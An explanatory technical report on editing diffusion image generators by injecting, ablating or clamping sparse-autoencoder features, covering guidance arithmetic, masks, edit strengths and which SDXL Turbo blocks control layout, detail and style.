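# Feature injection, ablation and clamping in image generators: what each changes and when

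## What can be changed inside an image generator while it works?

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Many of the best-known ones, including the Stable Diffusion family, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it bit by bit until a picture remains. People normally control an image generator by rewording the prompt. But the program computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it makes the picture, and anyone who can run the model on their own machine can change them partway through. Researchers mostly do this by adding a direction associated with a visual property (injection), removing that property's contribution (ablation), or holding that contribution at a fixed value (clamping).

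### From noise to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or piece of a word. A denoising network then runs repeatedly, and a decoder turns the result into pixels in a single pass. The denoising network works on a latent, a compressed version of the picture, rather than pixels. A separate network, an autoencoder, has already learned to compress images and restore them. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) compressed a 256 × 256 picture with three colour values per pixel to a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell, reducing 196,608 numbers to 4,096.

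Engineers train the denoising network by mixing a known amount of noise into the latent of a real picture and minimising the squared difference between the noise the network predicts and the noise they added. Generation starts from pure noise at t = 1. At each step, the network predicts the noise from the current latent, the time t and the prompt vectors. A sampling rule then removes some of that noise, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the network. At t = 0, the latent is ready for the decoder. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion v1.4. The network has the same weights at every step, so anyone changing its activations has to specify both the place in the network and the step.

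The prompt enters through cross-attention. Each image location produces a query, and each prompt vector produces a key and a value. The location then receives a weighted mix of the values, with the largest weights on those whose keys best match its query. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that this lets every location attend to the relevant parts of the prompt. Locations where a dog is taking shape can draw more heavily on the word "dog" than locations in empty sky.

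### Activations and the residual stream

Between one block of layers and the next, the state of the network is a grid. Each cell corresponds to a location in the picture and holds a vector. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, worked on SDXL Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, where the grid at the blocks they studied measures 16 × 16 and each vector has 1,280 entries. These blocks do not overwrite the grid. Each computes an update and adds it:

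output = input + update(input, prompt)

Each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Anything added at one block remains available to later blocks unless one of them cancels it, so a change at a single block can affect the finished picture.

Researchers can study either the update a block contributes or the total after that block, which also includes everything from before it. Surkov and colleagues studied the updates because they wanted to know what each block is responsible for. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the total. The choice affects what researchers find, but it makes no difference when they add a vector, because a vector added to the update is also added to the total.

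### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

The SDXL Turbo and Stable Diffusion v1.4 studies both use U-Nets. A U-Net has a down path that shrinks the grid in stages, a bottleneck where the grid is smallest, and an up path that enlarges it again. Skip connections carry activations from the down path straight to the up path, which preserves fine spatial detail. They can also make it harder to change the image by editing the bottleneck. Tinaz and colleagues needed large interventions there to get consistent results, and they suspect that information was bypassing their edit through the skip connections.

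The diffusion transformer drops this shape. Peebles and Xie cut the latent into small square patches and turned each patch into a token, which is one vector in a sequence. With patches two cells wide, a 32 × 32 latent gives 256 tokens. These pass through a stack of identical blocks (28 in the largest version, with 1,152 entries per token). The number of tokens never changes, so there is no bottleneck. Each token still belongs to a location, and each block still adds an update to a running total. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) includes a multiplier in the block rule that the network computes from the time t and the prompt, so the size of a block's update can vary from step to step.

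According to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), transformers have replaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models. Their designs differ. PixArt-α keeps cross-attention for the prompt, MMDiT processes text and image tokens in one joint attention operation with separate weights for each, and U-ViT retains long skip connections. Tinaz and colleagues expect the leakage problem to go away in diffusion transformers. They did not test this, but it is a reasonable guess for designs without long skip connections.

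### Many steps or one

Fifty passes through a large network are slow, so much recent engineering aims to reduce the number. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) describes the method behind SDXL Turbo. A student network starts from the weights of a trained diffusion model. It is trained to make pictures that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones, and to match the denoised output of a frozen teacher network. The trained student makes a picture in one to four steps. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), a survey, covers a family of these adversarial methods, some of which generate video in one step.

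A one-step model is convenient for research because there is only one pass to examine. But it has no early or late steps, so researchers can use it to study where in the network to intervene, but not when. There is fairly encouraging evidence that its lessons carry over to slower models. Surkov and colleagues fitted their analysis tools to SDXL Turbo's one-step process, then applied them without retraining to its four-step process and to the 20-step base model. The tools still accounted for most of the variation in the activations throughout. Earlier work steered generative adversarial networks (GANs), which make an image in one pass and so have layers but no denoising steps.

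### Classifier-free guidance

Many-step models usually run the network twice at every step. The technique is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blanked out the condition (the class label or prompt) at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. During generation the sampler takes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

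guided prediction = without prompt + g × (with prompt − without prompt)

Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without. At g = 1 the result is 0.5, as if there were no guidance. At g = 7.5 it is 0.3 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.8. A larger g ties the picture more closely to the prompt, and *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) notes the price, which is less variety among the pictures. (Ho and Salimans themselves write the strength as w, where w = g − 1, so a strength of zero in their notation is a strength of one in most later papers.)

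Guidance uses two passes, so steering can edit two sets of activations, and the result depends on which are edited. Suppose an edit shifts a pass's prediction by a small amount δ. If the edit is made in both passes, the shifts cancel in the difference between them, and the guided prediction moves by only δ. If it is made only in the prompted pass, the guided prediction moves by g × δ. Adding it in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the other increases the shift to (2g − 1) × δ. Real networks are not this linear, but the arithmetic fits what Surkov and colleagues found with the SDXL base model. Adding the same feature to both passes inhibited its effect, so they added it in one and subtracted it in the other. SDXL Turbo doesn't use guidance by default, so it doesn't have this problem.

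### Features, and why not single neurons

An edit could add or remove the activity of a single neuron, meaning one entry of an activation vector, and some of the GAN work did this. However, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent many more concepts than they have entries by giving each concept a direction, a particular mix of many entries, and using only a few of these directions at a time. From here on, a feature means a direction that tends to be active when a recognisable visual property is present. Its coefficient measures how strongly it is active at one image location and one denoising step.

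The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Given an activation vector h, it computes

s = σ(E(h − b) + a)  (encoder)

ĥ = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ + b  (decoder)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, a and b are learned offsets, and s is the list of coefficients. The features are the decoder directions, the vectors f₁ to fₙ. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero; a popular version, TopK, keeps only the k largest. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

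In a toy case, vectors have two entries and the dictionary holds three features of length one: "red" = (1, 0), "round" = (0, 1) and "fur" = (0.6, 0.8). The activation at some location is h = (3.1, 4.0). With the offsets set to zero, each feature's score is its dot product with h, which gives 3.1 for red, 4.0 for round, and 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 4.0 = 5.06 for fur. With k = 1, only fur is kept, and the reconstruction is 5.06 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.04, 4.05). The error is about (0.06, −0.05). Someone reading the two entries as neurons would have reported a lot of red and round at a location where the SAE's only active feature is fur.

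Real dictionaries are much bigger. Surkov and colleagues used 5,120 features for vectors of 1,280 entries and let up to 160 be active at a location, with one SAE per block for all locations. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each combination of block, step and guidance pass. Their "cartoon" feature from the middle of the process therefore does not automatically exist at other steps, and they had to look for the nearest match by comparing word labels. Even at these sizes, some reconstruction error remains, so they added and subtracted feature directions on the original activations instead of feeding the SAE's imperfect copy back into the network.

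Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons by moving one or the other from one generation into another. Features worked better in eight of nine kinds of edit, the exception being deleting an object. But an SAE that does well on its own training measure doesn't necessarily have a useful dictionary. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two one-step transformers and found that an SAE can reconstruct accurately while much of its dictionary space goes unused. Researchers name a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active, which establishes a correlation. Only an intervention can show whether adding the feature's direction produces the property.

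### Judging what changed

Most results can be described as changes to layout, style or texture. Layout means which objects are in the picture, where they are and how large. Style is the overall look, such as cartoon or oil painting. Texture is fine surface detail, which can change without altering the objects or their positions. In a photograph-like image of a dog beside a bench, moving the dog to the other side changes the layout, redrawing the scene as a watercolour changes the style, and roughening the bench's wood grain changes the texture. These categories are coarse, and a dress that turns from blue to red doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Xu and colleagues treat colour and material as separate categories.

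Most studies use two scores to measure a change. One is LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes how it is calculated. Both images go through an image classifier, and LPIPS compares their activations at several layers, weights the channels, averages over locations and sums over layers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) tested such measures against 484,000 human judgments, most of them choices between two distorted versions of a patch. The patches were kept to 64 × 64 pixels to focus on low-level similarity rather than meaning. LPIPS therefore measures how different a picture looks but not whether the difference is the one somebody asked for, so a successful cartoon edit and a ruined background can get the same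 score.

CLIP similarity, by contrast, measures how well an image matches the meaning of a description. CLIP is a model that maps images and texts into one shared space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the description's vector. The score is decent at detecting whether an image contains a dog, but poor at distinguishing which of two objects is red or which stands to the left, and at handling negation. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, mention search engines that return yellow coats for "not a yellow coat". They also argue, with a proof for a simplified world of objects and attributes, that no amount of training would fix these problems as long as the score is a cosine between two single vectors. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) adds that CLIP's training amplifies dominant attributes at the expense of others in the same image, and that one vector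 for the whole image captures little about any particular region. A steering experiment could therefore move an object from left to right exactly as intended and barely change the CLIP score. Surkov and colleagues plot CLIP similarity against LPIPS, and count an edit as better when it matches the new description more closely at the same LPIPS distance from the original image.

These comparisons mean little unless both pictures start from the same noise. Different starting noise changes which objects appear and where, even with the same prompt, so an observer could not tell whether the intervention or the noise caused a difference. With the same noise, Sauer and colleagues found that the general layout persisted even when they varied the number of steps from one to four. Experimenters therefore generate the picture once without the intervention and once with it, keeping the prompt, the noise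 and the sampling settings fixed. Some samplers also draw fresh noise at every step, and those draws must match too. One matched pair shows the effect for only one prompt and one starting noise, and the result may be due to luck, so Xu and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,000 cases, with ten source contexts for each of 100 target concepts.

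## What do injection, ablation and clamping do to the model's activations?

Injection, ablation and clamping all move an activation vector along a feature's direction. They differ in how far they move it, and in whether that distance depends on how active the feature already was. One formula covers all of them, at any single image location and denoising step:

new activation = old activation + (new coefficient − old coefficient) × feature direction

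The SAE encoder computes the old coefficient at that location, and the experimenter chooses the new one. If the feature direction has length one, as in the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained, changing the coefficient by 4 moves the activation a distance of 4. To edit several features at once, the experimenter adds one such term for each feature.

Suppose a feature stands for wood grain, and the picture shows a dog beside a wooden bench. The feature's coefficient is 3 at one location on the bench and 0 at one location on the dog.

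| Operation | New coefficient | Bench (old coefficient 3) | Dog (old coefficient 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection of 4 | old + 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Clamping at 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaling by 2 | 2 × old | 6 | 0 |

Injection changes both activations by 4 units. Clamping changes the bench's activation by 1 unit and the dog's by 4, so most of its effect is on the dog, which had no wood grain.

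### Where the feature is absent, and where it varies

Ablating or scaling the wood-grain feature doesn't change the dog, because the feature's activation there is already zero. This makes scaling a fairly safe way to exaggerate or tone down something already in the picture, since it only has an effect where the feature is active. Ablation is the same as scaling by 0 or clamping at 0.

The operations also affect variation across the picture differently. The coefficients for the bench and the dog start 3 units apart. Injection keeps them 3 apart, scaling by 2 puts them 6 apart, and clamping makes them equal. On a real bench the coefficient might range from 1 in the shade to 5 along a well-lit edge. Clamping at 4 would set it to 4 across the whole bench, lowering it along the lit edge. An experimenter who clamps a feature to strengthen it can therefore weaken it where it was strongest. But clamping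 gives the same coefficient in every picture, whereas the coefficient after injection depends on its starting value.

Injection is also the easiest to do. It needs only the feature's direction, so the SAE's encoder doesn't have to run during generation. The other operations need the feature's coefficient from before the edit, so the encoder must run at every location and step that the experimenter wants to edit.

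The SAE can give a feature a coefficient of 0 even when the activation has a component along that feature's direction. In the previous section's toy example, the SAE kept only fur and set red to 0, although the activation (3.1, 4.0) had 3.1 units along the red direction. Ablating red would change nothing, because ablation removes only what the SAE attributes to the feature. Clamping red at 4 would add 4 units and bring the total along that direction to 7.1.

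The old coefficient also depends on whether the SAE was trained on a block's update or the running total. This affects ablation but not injection. Suppose earlier blocks have contributed 2 units of wood grain and the current block adds 3. An SAE trained on updates, like those of Surkov and colleagues and Tinaz and colleagues, would ideally give a coefficient of 3, and ablating the feature would leave the earlier 2 units in place. An SAE trained on the total, like those of Xu and colleagues, would ideally give 5, and ablation would remove all 5 units. Either way, a later block can add the feature back.

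### Why researchers edit the original activations

The formula adds a vector to the original activation. There is a more obvious procedure, which is to encode the activation with the SAE, change the coefficient, decode the result, and hand that to the rest of the network. The trouble is that the SAE's copy is imperfect. If the original activation is h, the copy is ĥ and the error is e = h − ĥ, then the two procedures give

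encode, edit and decode: ĥ + (new − old) × direction

edit directly: h + (new − old) × direction

The results differ by e, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture. The first procedure discards e, so the picture changes even if the experimenter leaves every coefficient alone. In the toy example, ablating fur by decoding leaves (0, 0), while subtracting 5.06 × (0.6, 0.8) from the original activation leaves e, which is about (0.06, −0.05).

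Surkov and colleagues measured how much SDXL Turbo's pictures change when the SAE's copy replaces one block's update and no features are edited. They compared the resulting pictures with the originals for 100 random prompts. For an SAE with 5,120 features and 10 active at a time, the average LPIPS distance was 0.26 at a block on the U-Net's down path and 0.15 at one on the up path. With 20 active features, the distances fell to 0.22 and 0.11. The researchers describe the deviations as minor, but avoided them by editing the original activations instead of the SAE's copy.

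That was a sensible choice, because 0.26 is not small compared with the effect of a deliberate edit. In Tinaz and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.4, the most successful style edits had an average LPIPS of 0.385. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a reconstruction error of 0.26 could make up a good part of the measured change. Tinaz and colleagues' own SAEs lost more in reconstruction, explaining between 37% and 65% of the variance in the activations for the prompted pass, depending on the block, the step and the number of active features.

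Explained variance does not reliably predict how much an SAE's reconstruction changes the picture. In the SDXL Turbo test with 10 active features, the SAE on the down path explained 74% of the variance and the one on the up path explained 67%, yet the down-path reconstruction changed the picture more. A smaller error at an influential block can evidently do more harm than a larger one elsewhere.

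Direct addition keeps the SAE's errors out of the rest of the activation, but it doesn't correct errors in the edit itself. Ablation subtracts the amount the encoder estimates, so if that estimate is too low, some of the feature remains.

An SAE trained on rescaled activations learns its directions in the rescaled coordinates, so a feature's direction has to be converted back to the original coordinates before anyone adds it to the model's activations. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) used rescaling in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, which studies FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. Most of the variance in FLUX.1's residual stream lies in the first few dozen directions. When they trained SAEs on the raw activations, more than 99% of the features were dead (practically never active). Rescaling the activations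 so that all directions varied equally brought this below 30%. They then converted the SAE's reconstructions back to the original coordinates.

Xu and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem. Some of their SAEs received activations that LayerNorm had centred and rescaled separately for each token. For these SAEs, they subtracted the mean of the direction's entries and then set the direction's length to one, but did not try to undo LayerNorm's rescaling.

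### When the label and the arithmetic disagree

Papers do not use the names of these operations consistently, and readers are better off checking the equation than trusting the verb. In a set of illustrations, Surkov and colleagues show pictures with a feature "turned off" beside pictures with the same feature enhanced. They made both with this rule:

new update = old update + β × old coefficient × feature direction

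The new coefficient is therefore (1 + β) times the old one. Exact ablation requires β = −1, but to turn features off the paper used β = −6, which multiplies the coefficient by −5, so 3 becomes −15. For the enhanced pictures it used β = 6, which multiplies the coefficient by 7, so 3 becomes 21.

A coefficient of −15 reverses the feature rather than ablating it. The encoder in these SAEs replaces negative values with zero, so it never produces a negative coefficient. The SAE therefore cannot describe the resulting activation, and the network may rarely or never produce such an activation during ordinary generation.

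The images look as if turning a feature "off" reversed it. Surkov and colleagues found it remarkable that, among features from one block on the up path, turning a feature off and enhancing it often had opposite effects. One feature turned things blue when "off" and orange when enhanced, and two others swapped light and shadow. This is less remarkable given that the two edits change the activation by opposite amounts, −6S and +6S. Simply removing the feature might also have turned orange to blue, if the rest of the activation leaned towards blue, but an experiment at β = −6 can't establish that.

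The same paper also describes other operations as turning features off. With its painting tool, a user can "turn off" a feature by subtracting a chosen amount of it within a drawn area. This is an injection with a negative strength, and it brings the coefficient to zero only if the amount subtracted equals the coefficient. In another test, the researchers give the model an empty prompt and turn off all the other features at a block. This does turn them off, because the researchers discard the block's entire update and write a single feature in its place. They set that feature's coefficient to its average value when active, multiplied by 10 (the number of features normally active in that SAE) and by an adjustable factor. In this report's terms, they clamp one feature and ablate everything else. They also speak of "ablating" whole blocks, which means removing a block's complete update, including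 the part the SAE cannot reconstruct.

Tinaz and colleagues present a different mismatch. They wanted to confine an object, such as a bee or a book, to one quarter of the picture. Their first equation sets the coefficient of every relevant feature to β inside the chosen quarter and to 0 outside it. This is a clamp inside and an ablation outside. A second equation, which they describe as equivalent, states what they do to the activations:

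inside: new update = old update + β × (sum of the feature directions)

outside: new update = old update − (sum of the feature directions)

These are an injection and a fixed subtraction. For a given feature, the second equation changes the old coefficient s to s + β inside the quarter and to s − 1 outside. It agrees with the first equation only if s was 0 everywhere inside and 1 everywhere outside. With β = 4, an old coefficient of 3 inside the quarter becomes 7 instead of the 4 given by the first equation. Outside, a coefficient of 3 becomes 2 instead of 0, and a coefficient of 0 becomes −1 instead of staying at 0.

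To match the first equation, the inside line would have to add (β − s) times each direction, and the outside line would have to subtract s times each direction. The outside line needs only one more symbol to be an exact ablation, so the error may be in the printed equation rather than in the experiment. Inside the quarter, the mismatch hardly matters when β is much larger than s. But if the experiment ran as printed, it barely suppressed the object in the other three quarters, and the injection was almost entirely responsible for moving objects.

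### Masks

An experimenter who doesn't want to edit the whole picture multiplies the change by a mask, which is 1 at the chosen locations and 0 elsewhere. The formula becomes

new activation = old activation + mask × (new coefficient − old coefficient) × feature direction

Surkov and colleagues drew the mask by hand with a brush, and Shabalin and colleagues used rectangles. Xu and colleagues first generated the picture without the edit, ran a segmentation model to find the target object, and transferred its outline to the grid of image tokens. Style edits often use no mask, since a style normally covers the whole picture.

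A mask selects cells in a grid that is much coarser than the finished image. SDXL Turbo produces pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, but the grid at the edited blocks is 16 × 16, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. A mask on that grid can follow the outline of a bench but not the gaps between narrow slats. One of the transformers in the study by Xu and colleagues has a finer grid, with 64 × 64 tokens for a 1024 × 1024 picture, or 16 × 16 pixels per token. The bottleneck of Stable Diffusion v1.4, where Tinaz and colleagues intervened, has a grid of just 8 × 8, so sixteen cells cover a quarter of the picture.

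A mask confines an edit to chosen locations only at the block being edited. Later layers include self-attention, through which each location draws on the activations at all the others. An edit masked to a bench can therefore change how a dog well outside the mask looks in the finished image.

### What a strength of 4 means

The worked example used a strength of 4, but a strength can't be interpreted without its units, so the sizes of edits from different papers can't be compared by these numbers alone. Surkov and colleagues report a strength of 240 for some local texture edits in SDXL Turbo. Tinaz and colleagues used 400 to 4,000 for layout edits and 8 or 10 for style edits. Xu and colleagues show edits at 0.15 and 0.30.

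The simplest unit for an edit's strength is the coefficient that multiplies the direction. If the direction has length one, a strength of 240 adds a vector of length 240. How large that is relative to the activations depends on their length, which varies between models, blocks and steps. In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues found that residual-stream activations generally lengthen by about a factor of ten as denoising proceeds. An edit with a constant coefficient would therefore weaken relative to the activations, for example from 20% of their length to around 2%.

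Xu and colleagues avoid this by measuring strength relative to the typical size of the activations. Their rule is

new activation = old activation + mask × ρ × R(t) × feature direction

The direction has length one. R(t) is the root mean square of the activation lengths at that block and step, calculated in advance from a fixed set of unedited generations. If R(t) is 200, then ρ = 0.15 adds a vector of length 30. R(t) is calculated separately for each step, so the edit stays in the same proportion to a typical activation throughout. The same R(t) is used for every feature, so a strength of 0.15 moves the activation equally far whichever feature is chosen.

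A larger value is not always better, even in well-chosen units. In one of the paper's examples, an edit towards "red dress", doubling ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the mask without bringing the dress any closer to the description.

Tinaz and colleagues also found that one strength did not suit every object, but they normalise it differently. For layout edits, they multiply β by the norm (length) of the SAE's coefficient vector at each location, so locations with larger norms receive stronger edits. For style edits, they multiply β by each location's share of the total norm across the image, so the strengths add up to β. On an 8 × 8 grid, a β of 8 gives an average strength of 8 / 64 = 0.125 per location.

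This explains some of the gap between 8 and 4,000. Taken literally, a layout strength of 4,000 adds each feature's direction with a coefficient 4,000 times the length of the whole list of coefficients at that location, which should overwhelm everything else there. Yet other objects in the picture survived some of these edits. Either the rest of the network still works despite a very large disturbance, or the normalisation in the experiment was not quite the one described in the paper. In both cases, the published number is not a reliable guide to the size of the edit.

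The number of edited features also matters. For each object, Tinaz and colleagues edited every feature whose list of associated words included the object's name, adding β times each feature's direction. An object with ten such features would get a bigger total push than an object with two. This could be part of why a single β did not work across objects. Normalising by the length of the coefficient list does not correct for this difference.

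Repeating an edit has a similar effect. To inject features into FLUX.1, Surkov and colleagues added the scaled direction to the output of every layer from layer 18 onwards. Each addition stays in the running total unless a later layer cancels it, so a strength of 4 over ten layers could accumulate to 40. Editing at many denoising steps also repeats the edit. Shabalin and colleagues edited only the first five of seven steps because editing all seven produced noticeable artefacts.

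Even an edit of a sensible size may not visibly change the image. It always changes the activation, but the effect on the image depends on the rest of the network. Shabalin and colleagues injected a direction for anime style into FLUX.1, which changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person". They concluded that the prompt must already be related to the feature. Subtracting directions sometimes worked, but it removed only small details and required much more complex prompts. Part of the difficulty may be that subtracting a fixed amount where the feature is weak or absent makes its coefficient negative instead of zero.

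### Two passes under guidance

Under classifier-free guidance, whether an injection works can depend on which pass is edited. Surkov and colleagues showed this in the SDXL base model with a feature for tiger texture, number 4977 at one of the up-path blocks. When they added the feature in both passes, no tiger texture was visible, even at twice the strength they used in the other conditions. Adding it in the prompted pass alone worked, but adding it there and subtracting it in the unprompted pass worked best.

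This ranking matches the guidance arithmetic in the previous section. Suppose a normal-strength edit shifts one pass's prediction by δ, and g = 7.5, the value Tinaz and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Applying the edit at double strength in both passes then shifts the guided prediction by 2δ. Applying it at normal strength in the prompted pass alone shifts the guided prediction by 7.5δ, and adding it in one pass while subtracting it in the other shifts the guided prediction by 14δ.

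On this account, an edit made in both passes still has its ordinary effect of 2δ, but guidance doesn't amplify it, because guidance amplifies only what differs between the passes. Guidance does make the prompt several times stronger, so the edit is weaker relative to the prompt. This predicts a weak tiger texture rather than none, though it may be too faint to see. The evidence is a single illustration judged by eye, so it supports the ranking better than it supports any particular ratio.

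Ablating a feature only in the prompted pass sets its coefficient to zero there, but guidance multiplies the resulting shift in the prediction by the guidance scale g. If the feature was also active in the unprompted pass, the guided prediction can overshoot and move away from the feature, much as if the feature had been reversed. Ablating it in both passes avoids most of this overshoot but has a weaker effect.

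This arithmetic also casts some doubt on part of Tinaz and colleagues' explanation for the large strengths they needed. They suspect that the unprompted pass, as well as the skip connections, let information bypass their edit. Leaving the unprompted pass alone does make an edit weaker than subtracting the feature there would, at 7.5δ instead of 14δ in this example. But it makes the edit 7.5 times stronger than making the same edit in both passes would. If the arithmetic holds for their model, the skip connections are the more likely cause.

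## Which parts of the network control layout, detail and style?

Steering an image generator requires choosing a block as well as an operation. The fullest evidence on what the choice of block affects comes from Surkov and colleagues, who studied four blocks of the U-Net in SDXL Turbo. They found that one controls composition, one local detail, and one colour and texture, but they could not really explain the fourth. This division is useful in that model, though it is less clear-cut than these labels imply. Diffusion transformers have no down and up paths, and research has not yet produced a comparable map for them.

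### Removing one block at a time

The prompt enters SDXL Turbo's U-Net at eleven transformer blocks, each a stack of self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward layers. The blocks are named by position, so down.2.1 is on the down path, mid.0 is at the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 are on the up path. Surkov and colleagues deleted one block's update at a time and compared the resulting pictures with normal ones.

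Four of the eleven blocks stood out. Deleting down.2.1 changed the whole composition, including the framing and the sizes and orientations of objects. Deleting up.0.1 suggested that this block supplied most of the colour and texture. Deleting up.0.0 removed local details but mostly preserved the composition. Deleting mid.0 had a subtle effect that the researchers found hard to describe.

The researchers judged all this by eye on five prompts, which is enough to decide which blocks deserve closer study but is weak evidence for what each block does. Deleting a block's update also gives every later block an unusual input, so some of the damage may occur in those blocks. Users of the model already knew down.2.1 as the "composition" block and up.0.1 as the "style" block, so the researchers probably had those labels in mind when they looked at the pictures.

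### Single features in the four blocks

Surkov and colleagues then trained an SAE on each of the four blocks and changed individual features. In one case study, they used a prompt for a cinematic shot of a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party and examined the nine features in each block with the highest average activation.

At down.2.1, many of these features matched things in the scene. Turning one down removed the umbrellas and tents, and turning another down removed people from the background. A third changed the type of suit. (These are the β = −6 edits, which reverse a feature instead of ablating it.)

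The features at up.0.0 corresponded to smaller parts of things, such as suit buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw. Changing them usually had the expected effect, but three features, including one active on pavilions, were exceptions. Surkov and colleagues think features at this block often have little effect without related features at other blocks. For example, their ear feature is useful for editing a cat's ears, when the rest of the network is already producing a head.

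The features at up.0.1 were harder to connect to words in the prompt. They affected light and shadow, the texture of the sloth's hair, and the glow of the background lights. The researchers could also use this block to paint a texture onto one part of a picture with little effect elsewhere. Switching on the same kind of feature across the whole picture worked less well.

The mid.0 features are unusual because many of them are active in places that are easy to describe, yet changing them barely altered the picture. One is active on the bottom right of faces, another on necks, and another along the left border of the main object. A feature can apparently track something recognisable without giving an experimenter much control over it, which is a reason for caution about studies that only record activations.

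Surkov and colleagues followed the case study with measurements over many features:

| Block | Texture score | Colour spread | Change where the feature is active | Change where it is inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.16 | 86.2 | 128.9 | 105.6 |
| mid.0 | 0.14 | 84.7 | 59.9 | 29.8 |
| up.0.0 | 0.18 | 86.3 | 88.6 | 37.1 |
| up.0.1 | 0.20 | 73.8 | 98.9 | 34.7 |

The texture score is the CLIP similarity between the word "texture" and a picture from the empty-prompt test, in which a single feature replaces a block's entire update. Pictures from up.0.1 features look like swatches of material, while those from down.2.1 often show recognisable objects. The up.0.1 pictures also have higher texture scores, but the measure is crude, since photographs from a real texture collection scored only 0.18, less than the up.0.1 pictures.

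Colour spread measures how much pixel colours vary where a feature is active, with a maximum of 765. The lower figure for up.0.1 suggests that its features are more closely tied to particular colours. The difference is modest, and the evidence is correlational because the measurement didn't involve changing any features.

The last two columns show how much pixels changed, on the same scale, when the researchers added ten times a feature's existing contribution. The up.0.1 edits changed the active area nearly three times as much as the inactive area. For down.2.1 the ratio was only about 1.2, so an edit there changed much of the picture even where the feature had been absent. (The caption of the original table gives the two numbers in the opposite order, but that would contradict the researchers' own conclusion, so the caption is probably wrong.)

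"Composition" is also too narrow a name for the features in down.2.1. Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model that can read images, to caption them, and the captions include luxury kitchens, eyewear, sneakers and rustic wooden surfaces. Other features in the block are most active on cartoons and on anime characters. Their conference slides summarise the block's role as "Change style / add object", and EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project's web page, describes it as defining what the picture will show.

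So two blocks seem to affect style. Plausibly, down.2.1 affects the kind of picture, such as whether it is a cartoon, including the shapes and proportions typical of that kind, while up.0.1 affects how surfaces look. If so, down.2.1 might work better for turning a photograph into a cartoon, despite up.0.1's nickname.

### RIEBench

Case studies make it easy to pick good examples. To measure the features' effects more systematically, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark that uses feature transfer (copying feature coefficients from one generation into another). Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect. In one pair, the first prompt describes a cute little bunny with big eyes, and the second replaces the bunny with a pig. Features from the pig picture are then used to edit the bunny picture.

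The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate both pictures from the same starting noise and record the SAE coefficients at the four blocks.
2. Run a segmentation model to outline the bunny in one picture and the pig in the other.
3. Average each feature's coefficient inside each outline, over all locations and denoising steps. Divide by the total for all features, which gives the feature's share. Then rank the features by their share in the pig minus their share in the bunny.
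4. Generate the bunny picture again, this time adding the features at the top of the ranking and subtracting those at the bottom.

Suppose the pig's average coefficients are 5 for snout, 4 for big eyes and 1 for fur, and the bunny's are 4 for long ears, 4 for big eyes and 2 for fur. Dividing each coefficient by its animal's total of 10, then subtracting the bunny's result from the pig's, gives scores of 0.5 for snout, 0 for big eyes, −0.1 for fur and −0.4 for long ears. The experimenter would add snout and subtract long ears, but leave the big eyes unchanged because both animals have them to the same degree.

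The method depends on the type of edit. To add flowers to a woman's hair, for instance, the researchers used the outline of the flowers in both pictures. For style changes, they used the whole picture and gave each transferred feature the same coefficient throughout.

The prompts come from PIEBench, an older benchmark for image editing. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples in each of nine categories and kept those where the model had drawn everything relevant and the segmentation model had outlined it correctly. This left 296 examples, ranging from 20 for changing a pose to 47 for changing a style. The filter was necessary because something the model failed to draw can't be transferred, but it means that the results apply to cases where the model could already produce both pictures.

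At equal LPIPS distance, SAE features did better than two alternatives in every category except deleting an object, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. The first alternative was transferring individual neurons, of which each block has 51,200. The second was plain activation steering, which uses no features. To turn a bunny into a pig, it adds the block's complete update from inside the pig's outline and subtracts the update from inside the bunny's.

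Surkov and colleagues acknowledge that plain steering was still highly effective. As they transferred more features at normal strength, the results approached those of plain steering, up to the SAE's reconstruction error. The advantage of the SAE is that an experimenter can transfer only the most relevant features. It offers much less to someone who wants to replace everything inside the outline.

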